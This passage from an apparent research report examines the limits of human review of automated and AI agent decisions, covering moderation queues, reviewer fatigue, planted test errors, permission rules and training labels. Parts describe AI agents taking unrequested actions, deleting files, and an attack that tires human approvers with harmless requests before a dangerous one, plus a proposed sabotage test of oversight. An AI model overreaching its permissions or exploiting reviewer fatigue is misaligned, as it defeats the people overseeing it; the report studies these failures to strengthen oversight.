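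These are long-run averages, and the queue can take days to reach them when a team is working near capacity. Larger teams also have shorter delays at the same level of busyness. A team that can clear 1,000 cases an hour and receives 990 is as busy as one that can clear 100 and receives 99, but its cases take an average of 6 minutes in this model instead of 60, because it has room for ten more cases an hour instead of one. Large platforms can therefore keep their reviewers busier than small platforms can without longer delays, provided any reviewer can take any case. They lose much of this advantage if they have to divide the staff by language or subject.

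### An admission rule that depends on the queue

In place of the fixed thresholds they criticize, Lykouris and Weng propose a rule for content moderation that sends a post to reviewers only if the loss that review would avoid is greater than the delay it would impose on other posts:

$$\text{send a post of kind } k \text{ to review if}\quad \beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\;\ge\;Q_k(t).$$

Here *r* is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, and ℓ is the number of periods people keep seeing it, so *r*ℓ is the total loss that a prompt review would avoid. *Q* is the number of posts of the same kind already waiting, used as an estimate of delay. The weight β puts *r*ℓ and *Q* on the same scale. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the oldest post of the kind with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review each kind.

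The loss *r* can be larger for posts that look less borderline. Suppose that half the posts of one kind do 1 unit of harm each and the other half do 1 unit of good. Whether the software keeps or removes them all, it loses 0.5 units per post. Suppose that 10% of the posts of a second kind do 20 units of harm each and 90% do 4 units of good. These posts do good on average, so the software keeps them all and loses 2 units per post. Reviewing a post of the second kind therefore avoids four times as much loss on average, even though the second kind looks much less borderline.

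Lykouris and Weng tested their rule in a simulation with two kinds of posts, one usually harmless and one borderline. Staffing followed a repeating cycle of nine reviewers for 4,000 periods, then two for 1,000. In each cycle, about 2,000 borderline posts arrived and the reviewers could handle about 1,900 posts. Under a fixed rule that sends every borderline post to review, the backlog therefore grows by about 100 posts per cycle, even though there are more than enough reviewers for most of the cycle. If people see posts for 500 periods, their rule with the recommended β sends a borderline post to review when at most five others are waiting, and a usually harmless post when at most one other is waiting.

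The new rule performed almost as well as an ideal plan. Five alternatives that ignored queue length did much worse, including one based on advance knowledge of arrivals and staffing.

Lykouris and Weng also prove a limit on the rule's regret, the extra loss per period compared with a planner who knows arrivals and staffing in advance and whose chosen posts get reviewed without delay:

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\; w\sqrt{K\,\ell_{\max}}+K.$$

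*K* is the number of kinds of posts, and ℓ_max is the longest time any post stays visible. The planner has to stay within the reviewers' capacity over stretches of up to *w* periods. ≲ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the limit rises only about tenfold.

Sending nothing to review, or sending everything, can be much worse. Suppose one post arrives in every period and a reviewer needs two periods for each. If the platform sends every post, the queue grows by one post every two periods, and reviewers soon reach posts only after people have stopped looking at them. Here, the regret of both policies grows in direct proportion to how long posts stay visible, so it would rise a hundredfold if posts stayed visible a hundred times as long. A fixed threshold can do as badly as no review, since every post in an unlucky stretch may fall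 just outside it. Lykouris and Weng also show that in some settings, no policy in a broad class can keep regret from growing at least as fast as the square root of the time posts stay visible.

A small regret does not mean few mistakes, because the ideal planner also leaves most posts unreviewed when reviewers are scarce. The model also assumes that reviewers never err. If they catch only 40% of the machine's errors, a review avoids much less loss than *r*ℓ, and the rule would send too many posts. An operator could correct for this by estimating the loss that real reviewers avoid. (A version for platforms that don't know the losses in advance also sends some posts to reviewers for the value of their labels.)

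### Moderators at Meta and TikTok

Facebook's figures for spring 2023 were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. If each reviewer spent two minutes on a post and worked six hours a day, 21 days a month, together they could have examined about 57 million posts a month, or about one in a thousand. Even at ten seconds a post, they could have examined only about 1%, and software has long made nearly all the decisions at this scale.

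Platforms are now reducing the human share of review further. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that AI handles 50% of Meta's content review tasks and that the company wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026. These percentages refer to tasks, although the headline refers to staff. The tasks must be ones that would otherwise go to reviewers, since people never reviewed close to half of all posts. If the number of tasks stayed the same, going from 50% to 90% would cut the human work by four fifths.

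The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, reports from Meta's latest disclosures that the company's moderation headcount for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, a drop of 23%. Over roughly the same period, users' reports on Instagram rose by almost 38% for terrorist content and about 22% for child sexual exploitation material compared with the second half of 2025, while every major category of report fell on Facebook. Users often report posts that break no rule, so these figures measure how much material arrives for review rather than how much of it is harmful.

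TikTok is making similar cuts. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that layoffs at TikTok and Meta affect hundreds of moderation workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies are turning to AI but also moving part of the work elsewhere, so a smaller staff in one country may not mean less human review overall.

Judging whether capacity is keeping up would require waiting times for deferred posts and error rates for automatic decisions, from before and after the cuts, which these figures don't provide. If Meta is right that its new systems make fewer mistakes than people would, that would justify a smaller staff, but its employees' accounts of wrongful removals suggest that the cuts may have come too soon.

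### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, YouTube abruptly lost much of its reviewing capacity when it sent many reviewers home. It let software remove more videos without human review. It had to either leave up more harmful videos or take down more harmless ones, and the company said it chose to remove too much in the areas of violent extremism and child safety.

YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6.1 million in the previous three months. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from roughly a quarter to a half. YouTube therefore restored about 1.4% of the videos it removed after an appeal, up from about 0.7%. The true share of wrongful removals was probably higher in both periods, because most people do not appeal. In September, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing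 back more human reviewers.

The change saved labour, because reviewing the extra 160,000 or so appeals took a tiny fraction of the work that checking 11.4 million videos before removal would have taken. Much of the burden fell on people whose harmless videos stayed down until somebody considered an appeal. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the episode is better evidence of what happens when reviewers suddenly become scarce than of how accurately a platform could moderate without them today.

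### Waymo's remote assistants

A driverless car that cannot decide what to do may need an answer within seconds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has people who answer its cars' questions about confusing situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one person for every 43 vehicles, and less than two minutes of staff time per ride. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes a total staff of about 300, each working 40 hours a week.

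The low number is possible because assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a request for information, an assistant gives advice, and the car's software may use or reject it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

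The arrangement also depends on cars needing help at different times. If one car in ten needed help at the same moment, 300 requests would reach 70 people. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out, but that so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. Average demand would have been a poor guide to this surge, because one event made many cars uncertain at the same time. A new kind of fraud or a breaking news story could cause similar surges in other review queues.

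Waymo's figures leave out how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders can't work out how close its remote assistants are to full capacity. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven companies about remote assistance. In March, it reported a "stunning lack of transparency" and safety practices that varied widely across the industry (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

### Sending fewer cases to tired reviewers

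Counting reviewers and hours treats each hour as equally useful. Some researchers have tried to make deferral depend on how tired the reviewer is. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, call their method FALCON. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. After the warm-up, accuracy following ρ reviews is

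$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-m)}},$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. With one set of values that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, and a session of 200 pictures, the reviewer starts at 90%, peaks at nearly 100% after ten reviews, and is down to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Each deferral makes the reviewer slightly worse on every later case, an effect that ordinary learning to defer ignores. FALCON therefore learns by trial and error over whole sessions. At each step, the model receives the picture and the number of cases the reviewer has already done, then chooses whether the reviewer or the machine decides. It earns a point for each correct answer, and penalties keep the share of deferred cases within set limits. A good policy defers the pictures on which the machine is weak, and defers fewer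 as the reviewer tires.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and the emotions that photographs convey. Averaged over all levels of coverage, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. On everyday objects, its lead grew from 0.8 points with a reviewer who hardly tired to 5 points with one who tired rapidly, when all the methods had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test.

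All the reviewers were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues simulated people reviewing images of colon tissue, using a fatigue curve from real radiologists whose detection rate had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, regardless of how hard the image was, and never recovered from fatigue during a session. FALCON's advantage might be smaller with people whose fatigue doesn't follow a smooth curve.

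Mou and colleagues' model learns from past records how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a session, instead of relying on an assumed curve. It also receives the result of the reviewer's most recent deferred case. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three crowdworkers labelling small photographs.

| Accuracy pattern taken from | Ordinary learning to defer | With changes in accuracy taken into account |
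|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Crowdworker 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Crowdworker 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

Mou and colleagues then replayed the 200 answers each crowdworker had actually given. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Mou and colleagues had chosen crowdworkers whose accuracy changed during the session. Most crowdworkers in that collection showed no large decline, so the gain for a typical reviewer would probably be smaller. With simulated reviewers of hateful tweets, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points. The method also helped on chest X-rays, but for that test Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the changes in the simulated radiologists' accuracy to make differences between methods easier to see.

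Most of the improvement came from accounting for how reviewers' accuracy usually changes over a session, and little came from using the reviewer's recent results. Withholding those results reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each position in the session, did about as well as the full model. This is useful because organizations rarely know straight away whether a reviewer was right. An organization could instead measure average accuracy for each hour of a shift and defer fewer cases to reviewers in the weaker hours. Recent results mattered more when a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added no more than about 0.6 points in the tests.

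Neither method adds reviewing capacity. When reviewers tire, both let the machine decide more of the uncertain cases, which makes sense only if the machine is then more accurate than the tired reviewer. Passing the case to a rested colleague, if one is available, would often be better. A system that stops sending cases to a reviewer also stops getting evidence about that person, so it can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use records of accuracy over time to monitor individual workers.

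### Turan's simulation of an overloaded reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to coding agents and finds that asking for approval of everything can be less safe than asking for approval of some things. The simulation uses 125 actions, such as deploying code or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. A language model scores the risk of each action, and actions above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one after ℓ reviews is

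$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr).$$

The reviewer catches everything until the number of reviews reaches the capacity *C*. The chance of catching something then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
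|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer misses no dangerous actions in the first 25 reviews, an average of 41% in the next 40, and 80% in the last 60. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, 52% would get through, close to the simulation's 57%. By the same formula, 125 reviews are equivalent to about 61 perfect ones, and 80 reviews (64% of the actions) to about 52. Sending all 125 actions therefore adds the equivalent of only nine perfect reviews, and harmless actions take up some of the early reviews, when the reviewer is most attentive.

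The order of the queue also matters. If the reviewer always saw the riskiest actions first, sending every action for review would be at least as safe in this model as sending only some, because the extra actions would come last and the reviewer would still catch at least a fifth of the dangerous ones among them. A moderation team can sort its queue this way, but a coding agent that needs permission for its next step usually can't wait for riskier requests to arrive and be reviewed first.

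An attacker could also use harmless requests to tire the reviewer before making a dangerous one. Turan simulated this with a reviewing capacity of 25. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, an attacker who made 50 harmless requests first had a 40% chance of getting the dangerous one approved. When it sent 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless requests. After 250 harmless requests, the chance of success was about 80% under both policies, so sending fewer actions for approval delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

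Real reviewers may start with a much lower catch rate than the simulated one. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending people like them fewer requests could at best keep their catch rate at about 17%.

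## Whether breaks, test cases and better interfaces keep reviewers attentive

Organizations have also tried to help reviewers catch a larger share of errors, and different remedies suit different reasons for missing them. Planted test cases make errors less rare, and breaks help reviewers who tire. A second reader, or a screen that hides the machine's answer, should help reviewers who defer to the machine, and clearer requests should help those who approve out of habit.

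### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat had been added. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

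The system also records every hit and miss, which gives each screener a score. In the United States, airport security directors must check these scores monthly and send anyone below a target for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

Planting threats should make screeners more willing to object. Suppose reviewers handle 5,000 decisions a day from a good system, and only 15 (0.3%) are wrong. Reviewers like the one in the signal detection example would catch 29% of these, or about four. Adding 139 planted errors raises the share of wrong decisions to 3%. If the reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, their catch rate rises to 60%, or nine of the 15. But their wrong overrides also rise, from one or two a day to about 20. Reviewing the planted cases also takes about seven hours, at three minutes each. Even ignoring that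 time, planting errors is worthwhile only if a missed error does about four times as much harm as a wrong override.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 71 professional screeners. The experiment compared sessions in which an eighth of the bags contained a threat with sessions in which half did. When threats were common, screeners found more of them and raised more false alarms, but they were no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Although they knew the share of threats in advance, they kept adjusting how readily they objected after the session began. Reviewers' readiness to object may therefore depend less on being told that a system makes many errors than on finding some themselves.

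Both shares in that experiment were far above an airport's 3%. Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research on rare targets has found the problem hard to fix. If every screener sees false weapons, airport records can't show whether they help screeners find real ones.

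The scores are better established as a measurement. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 per screener were enough to rank screeners roughly, provided the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Deciding fairly who needed retraining took more than 200 on average. The screeners also faced 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

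Screeners caught only 79% of the items in those covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the projected false threats. Some projected threats are easier to spot because they look unrealistic, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimated that removing the poorly aligned threats would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Familiarity may also inflate the hit rate. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognize the same thousand or so images.

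The scores also leave out false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not separate these rejections from mistaken alarms. A screener could raise a score by suspecting every bag. An organization that plants errors among automated decisions can avoid this problem by also including cases that it knows the machine got right.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes a long time in a slow queue. A reviewer who sees 140 cases a day, 3% of them with planted errors, sees about four planted errors a day and needs roughly five weeks to reach 100. The whole team, reviewing 5,000 cases a day, sees 150. An organization can therefore track the team's catch rate daily, but it should be slow to judge individuals. It also has to control who can change the tests. US government auditors reported in *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives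 Detection Equipment* (1999) that the aviation regulator had introduced threat image projection without adequate instructions, guidance on its settings or control of its passwords.

### Time limits and daily caps

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, followed by a ten-minute break or a different job at the checkpoint. Buser thinks the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of baggage screening.

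The 71 screeners in Buser's experiment worked for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and some without. Detection did not decline in either group, and breaks did not affect it. Screeners without breaks reported more distress, which is a reason to give breaks even if they don't improve accuracy.

Buser then tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners could continue for up to 60 minutes and stop whenever they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group stopped after 35 minutes on average. Over about 250,000 images, their hit rate fell with time only when images arrived quickly. They also made decisions faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. Because tired screeners could stop, these long sessions look safer than compulsory ones would be, but letting people stop is also a sensible way to run long sessions. Buser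 suggests that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

In an earlier airport study that Buser describes, the loss was two percentage points over half an hour when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. Reviewers who take three minutes over each case work much more slowly, so a strict 20-minute limit would probably do little for their catch rate. In Buser's field study, differences between people accounted for 9.9% of the variation in hits, compared with 1.8% for time on task, workload, date and time of day together. Choosing and training reviewers may therefore do more good than shortening their sessions.

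In cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, US federal rules limit work per day rather than per session. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread that maximum over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories must not treat the maximum as a target. These rules limit both haste and fatigue, but they don't address the rarity of abnormal cells.

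Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases that the first reader called negative, choosing some at random and others from high-risk patients. The random cases are useful mainly for estimating how many abnormalities readers miss, as in a random audit of automatic decisions. The high-risk cases give the second reader a better chance of finding missed abnormalities.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate the people who supervise AI agents and add deliberate pauses at important decisions. The airport results suggest testing such measures before relying on them.

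### Second readers and hidden answers

A second reader can catch what the first missed, whatever the reason. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory version of mammogram reading in which pairs of people missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. In another experiment in the paper, people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for every type. A company could similarly have one reviewer check a refund claim for fraud and another check whether the policy covers it.

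If two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. In the queue of 5,000 cases with 1,800 errors, the second reader would correct up to 288 more. If either reader can override the machine, the second would also add about 63 wrong overrides, for a net gain of 225. Reviewers could instead use the same 250 hours to check the next 5,000 least certain cases, which would need to contain about 400 errors (8%) to produce an equal gain. If they contain fewer, double reading is better, unless the two readers tend to miss the same errors. The Swedish mammography trial involved a similar choice, with second readings reserved for high-risk examinations.

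Two reviewers who see the machine's answer may both defer to it. The surest way to prevent this is to hide the answer, as Texas does when people score essays. Reviewers then have to do the whole task without the machine's help, even on cases it gets right. Hiding the answer suits tasks such as essay scoring better than the review of a long investigation, which could take hours to redo.

A compromise is to ask for the reviewer's view before showing the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021), people used an AI system's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Together, these three groups accepted fewer of the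 system's wrong suggestions than people who immediately got the advice and an explanation, though they still accepted some. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

The heart-sound trial found no such benefit from judging first, because physicians gave up correct verdicts after seeing the advice. An organization could guard against this by recording the first verdict and sending disagreements to a third person, even if the reviewer later changes their mind, as in the silent comparison of refund claims.

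Showing reviewers the machine's reasons may not help them find its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. An explanation usually supports one answer, so the reader may judge whether the argument sounds plausible instead of working out the answer, and a language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong one. JD.com's fraud experts accepted far more analyses from the system that gave better explanations, although it wrongly flagged more harmless cases.

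Reasons help more when the reviewer can check them quickly. A reviewer can look up both facts in "The policy excludes parcels over 30 kilograms, and this one weighed 34", but has to take "The claim shows several signs of fraud" on trust. An interface that links each reason to the relevant document, and also shows evidence against the decision, might reduce deference, but an operator would have to test that with planted errors.

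### Plans, single requests and rules written in advance

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That may be true, since a plan describes what the agent is trying to do, while a single request may show only a line of code. But one plan can lead to many requests. If users rejected each request independently 3% of the time, they would reject at least one request in 39% of tasks with 16 requests, the same rate as for plans. Users also reject plans because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

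Another approach is to let people write rules before the agent starts, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

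One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to participants. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules written in advance |
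|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on rules and requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan had added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), but only 16 of them wrote rules.

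The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved most of what the assistant asked to do. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every attempt to read private information was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category.

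It's less clear why people who had written rules approved more when asked. They saw only the actions their own rules referred to them, so those who objected most strongly may have chosen "never" and been left out of that comparison. This can't explain the whole result, because the group also blocked less when "never" rules are counted. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so asking them about it would not have revealed the difference.

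Using a model to select which actions people reviewed saved eight approval requests per person but did not make people more careful with the rest. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, which made up 70% of that group's approval requests, compared with 39% for people asked to approve every action. Users with the model still blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the other group did.

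However, an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the call. The day was also simulated, so no real money or messages were involved. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people use "ask" than about how often they would approve something harmful.

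### Showing effects instead of commands

Even careful reviewers can miss a problem if the request leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports included deleted home folders and leaked passwords, as well as security flaws that had not yet caused harm. User approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups.

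Those 31 requests showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reading the request more carefully would not help unless the user also opened the script. People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so these figures show how approval fails but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

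Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent work on provisional changes. The agent sees the effects of each command and can reverse them. When it finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent still needs the user's permission to read sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

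In eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. These tests show that a system can preserve the chance to correct a mistake, but not how often people would take it. People might approve a long list of changed files at the end of a session as quickly as they approve a stream of commands. Planting a harmful change in that list would test this directly.

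### What to measure

Many organizations already record how often reviewers override the machine, but a fall in that rate can mean two different things. In the queue of 5,000 cases, reviewers who catch 80% of the 1,800 errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct decisions make about 1,500 overrides a day. Suppose that number falls to 750.

| | The system improved | Reviewers became less attentive |
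|---|---|---|
| Errors in the queue | 833 | 1,800 |
| Overrides | 750 | 750 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 38% |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 167 | 1,114 |

Planted errors would distinguish the two cases, since reviewers would catch about 80 in every 100 in one and 38 in the other. The planted errors need to be about as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes, and an organization can find suitable examples in its audit samples. It also has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect if the reviewer approves it. Decisions known to be correct should go into the same queue to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

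*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents that do research. Developers would instruct an agent to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, and would then report the share of attempts that oversight detects. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate because the test needs a safe copy of the real working environment. It cautions that a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight achieved in real work.

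A gradual fall in the time reviewers spend on each case is hard to interpret, because Buser's screeners sped up during their sessions but found fewer threats only under a heavy load. Comparing how long reviewers spend on planted errors they catch with how long they spend on those they miss is more informative. If they spend much less time on the misses, they are probably not looking closely enough. If they spend just as long, training or a better display may help more than telling them to slow down.

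Agreement between reviewers can also be misleading, because two people who approve everything agree 100% of the time. The second reviewer should judge the case without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's verdict. If reviewers often disagree on ordinary cases but reliably catch planted errors, the problem is probably an unclear rule rather than poor attention.

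## Whether reviewers' decisions are good enough to train on

A reviewer's mistake can do more harm as a training label than as a decision, because the next model may repeat it on every similar case. In the example of 100,000 decisions a day, only the 5,000 reviewed cases produce labels. Reviewers who catch 80% of the machine's errors leave about 8% of those labels wrong, and reviewers who catch 40% leave 23% wrong. A model can often learn from such labels if the mistakes are scattered at random, because correct labels on similar cases outnumber them. But most of these mistakes are machine errors that reviewers accepted, so they tend to fall on the same kinds of case.

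### Cases that never get a label

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the first full account of what happens when past decisions determine which cases have labels. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges don't release defendants at random, so a model may look accurate on those released and fail on the rest.

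Reviewers see only the cases the model is uncertain about. Suppose a model confidently approves refund claims whenever the customer attaches a photograph of the damage, and fraudsters start attaching pictures from the internet. The model remains confident, so no reviewer sees these claims. Retraining on more reviewed cases would not correct the mistake, because none of them would be a false claim with a photograph. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general loop, in which an organization learns the right answer only for cases on one side of a threshold and trains the next model on those cases.

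Let *X* be the recorded details of a case, *Y* the right answer, and *D* = 1 if the case has a label. A model trained on labelled cases estimates the first of these quantities, but the organization needs the second:

$$\Pr(Y\mid X,\,D=1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(Y\mid X).$$

Standard statistical corrections can account for the difference between labeled cases and all cases if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, pointed out that this is often untrue. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant facing a murder charge may be ineligible for release, so no data exist on what such defendants would do if released. A confidence threshold has the same effect because claims that score above it are never reviewed.

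De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff choose which calls to investigate, and only the investigated calls have data on whether the child went into care within two years. The researchers filled part of this gap by assuming that staff were right about the kinds of call they almost never investigated. This hardly changed the model's overall performance on the real data, because staff consistently dismissed only a few kinds of call. In a partly artificial version of the data with many consistently dismissed calls, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

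The method depends on consistent experts being right. If all the staff shared a prejudice, the model would learn it. Applying the method to a machine's confident decisions would be circular, since the machine's consistency is what the organization needs to check.

### Labels copied from the machine

A reviewer who accepts a suggestion without checking it records the machine's output as a human judgement. If a coding agent asks permission for 1,000 harmful actions and reviewers block 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the log will label 136 actions as dangerous and 864 as safe. If nothing distinguishes the 136 from the others, a model trained on this log will approve all 1,000 and do worse than the reviewers.

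Testing the model on the same log would hide the failure. A model that approves every action would score 86.4%, while a model that correctly blocks them all would score 13.6%.

Overrides are more reliable labels than acceptances, as the queue of 5,000 cases shows.

| Catch rate | Overrides that are right | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,440 of 1,504 (96%) | 3,136 of 3,496 (90%) |
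| 40% | 720 of 784 (92%) | 3,136 of 4,216 (74%) |

An organization could therefore give more weight in training to cases where reviewers overrode the model. It would still need to include decisions they upheld, because a model trained only on its own mistakes would learn to reverse good decisions too.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions change people's labels. They had 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations, on subjects such as vaccination, and choose the themes in each one. Some groups also saw the model's suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

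The suggestions saved no time, but people who saw them generally felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the model against these labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. Although the model had not changed, its score rose by as much as 0.56 on some themes.

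People failed about 12% of simple comprehension checks, with no significant difference between groups, so inattention is not an obvious explanation. The themes were open to interpretation, and people working without help often disagreed, which gave a plausible suggestion a lot of influence. Some of the assisted labels may have been better than the unassisted ones, but the experiment can't show this because its only standard was the majority view of people working without help. Either way, labels that a model suggested are not independent evidence of that model's accuracy.

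Some systems are designed to make reviewers think harder. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, makes reviewers choose a label from a list instead of clicking "approve". This is unlikely to be enough while reviewers can see the machine's answer, because the crowdworkers also had to choose labels and the suggestions still influenced them.

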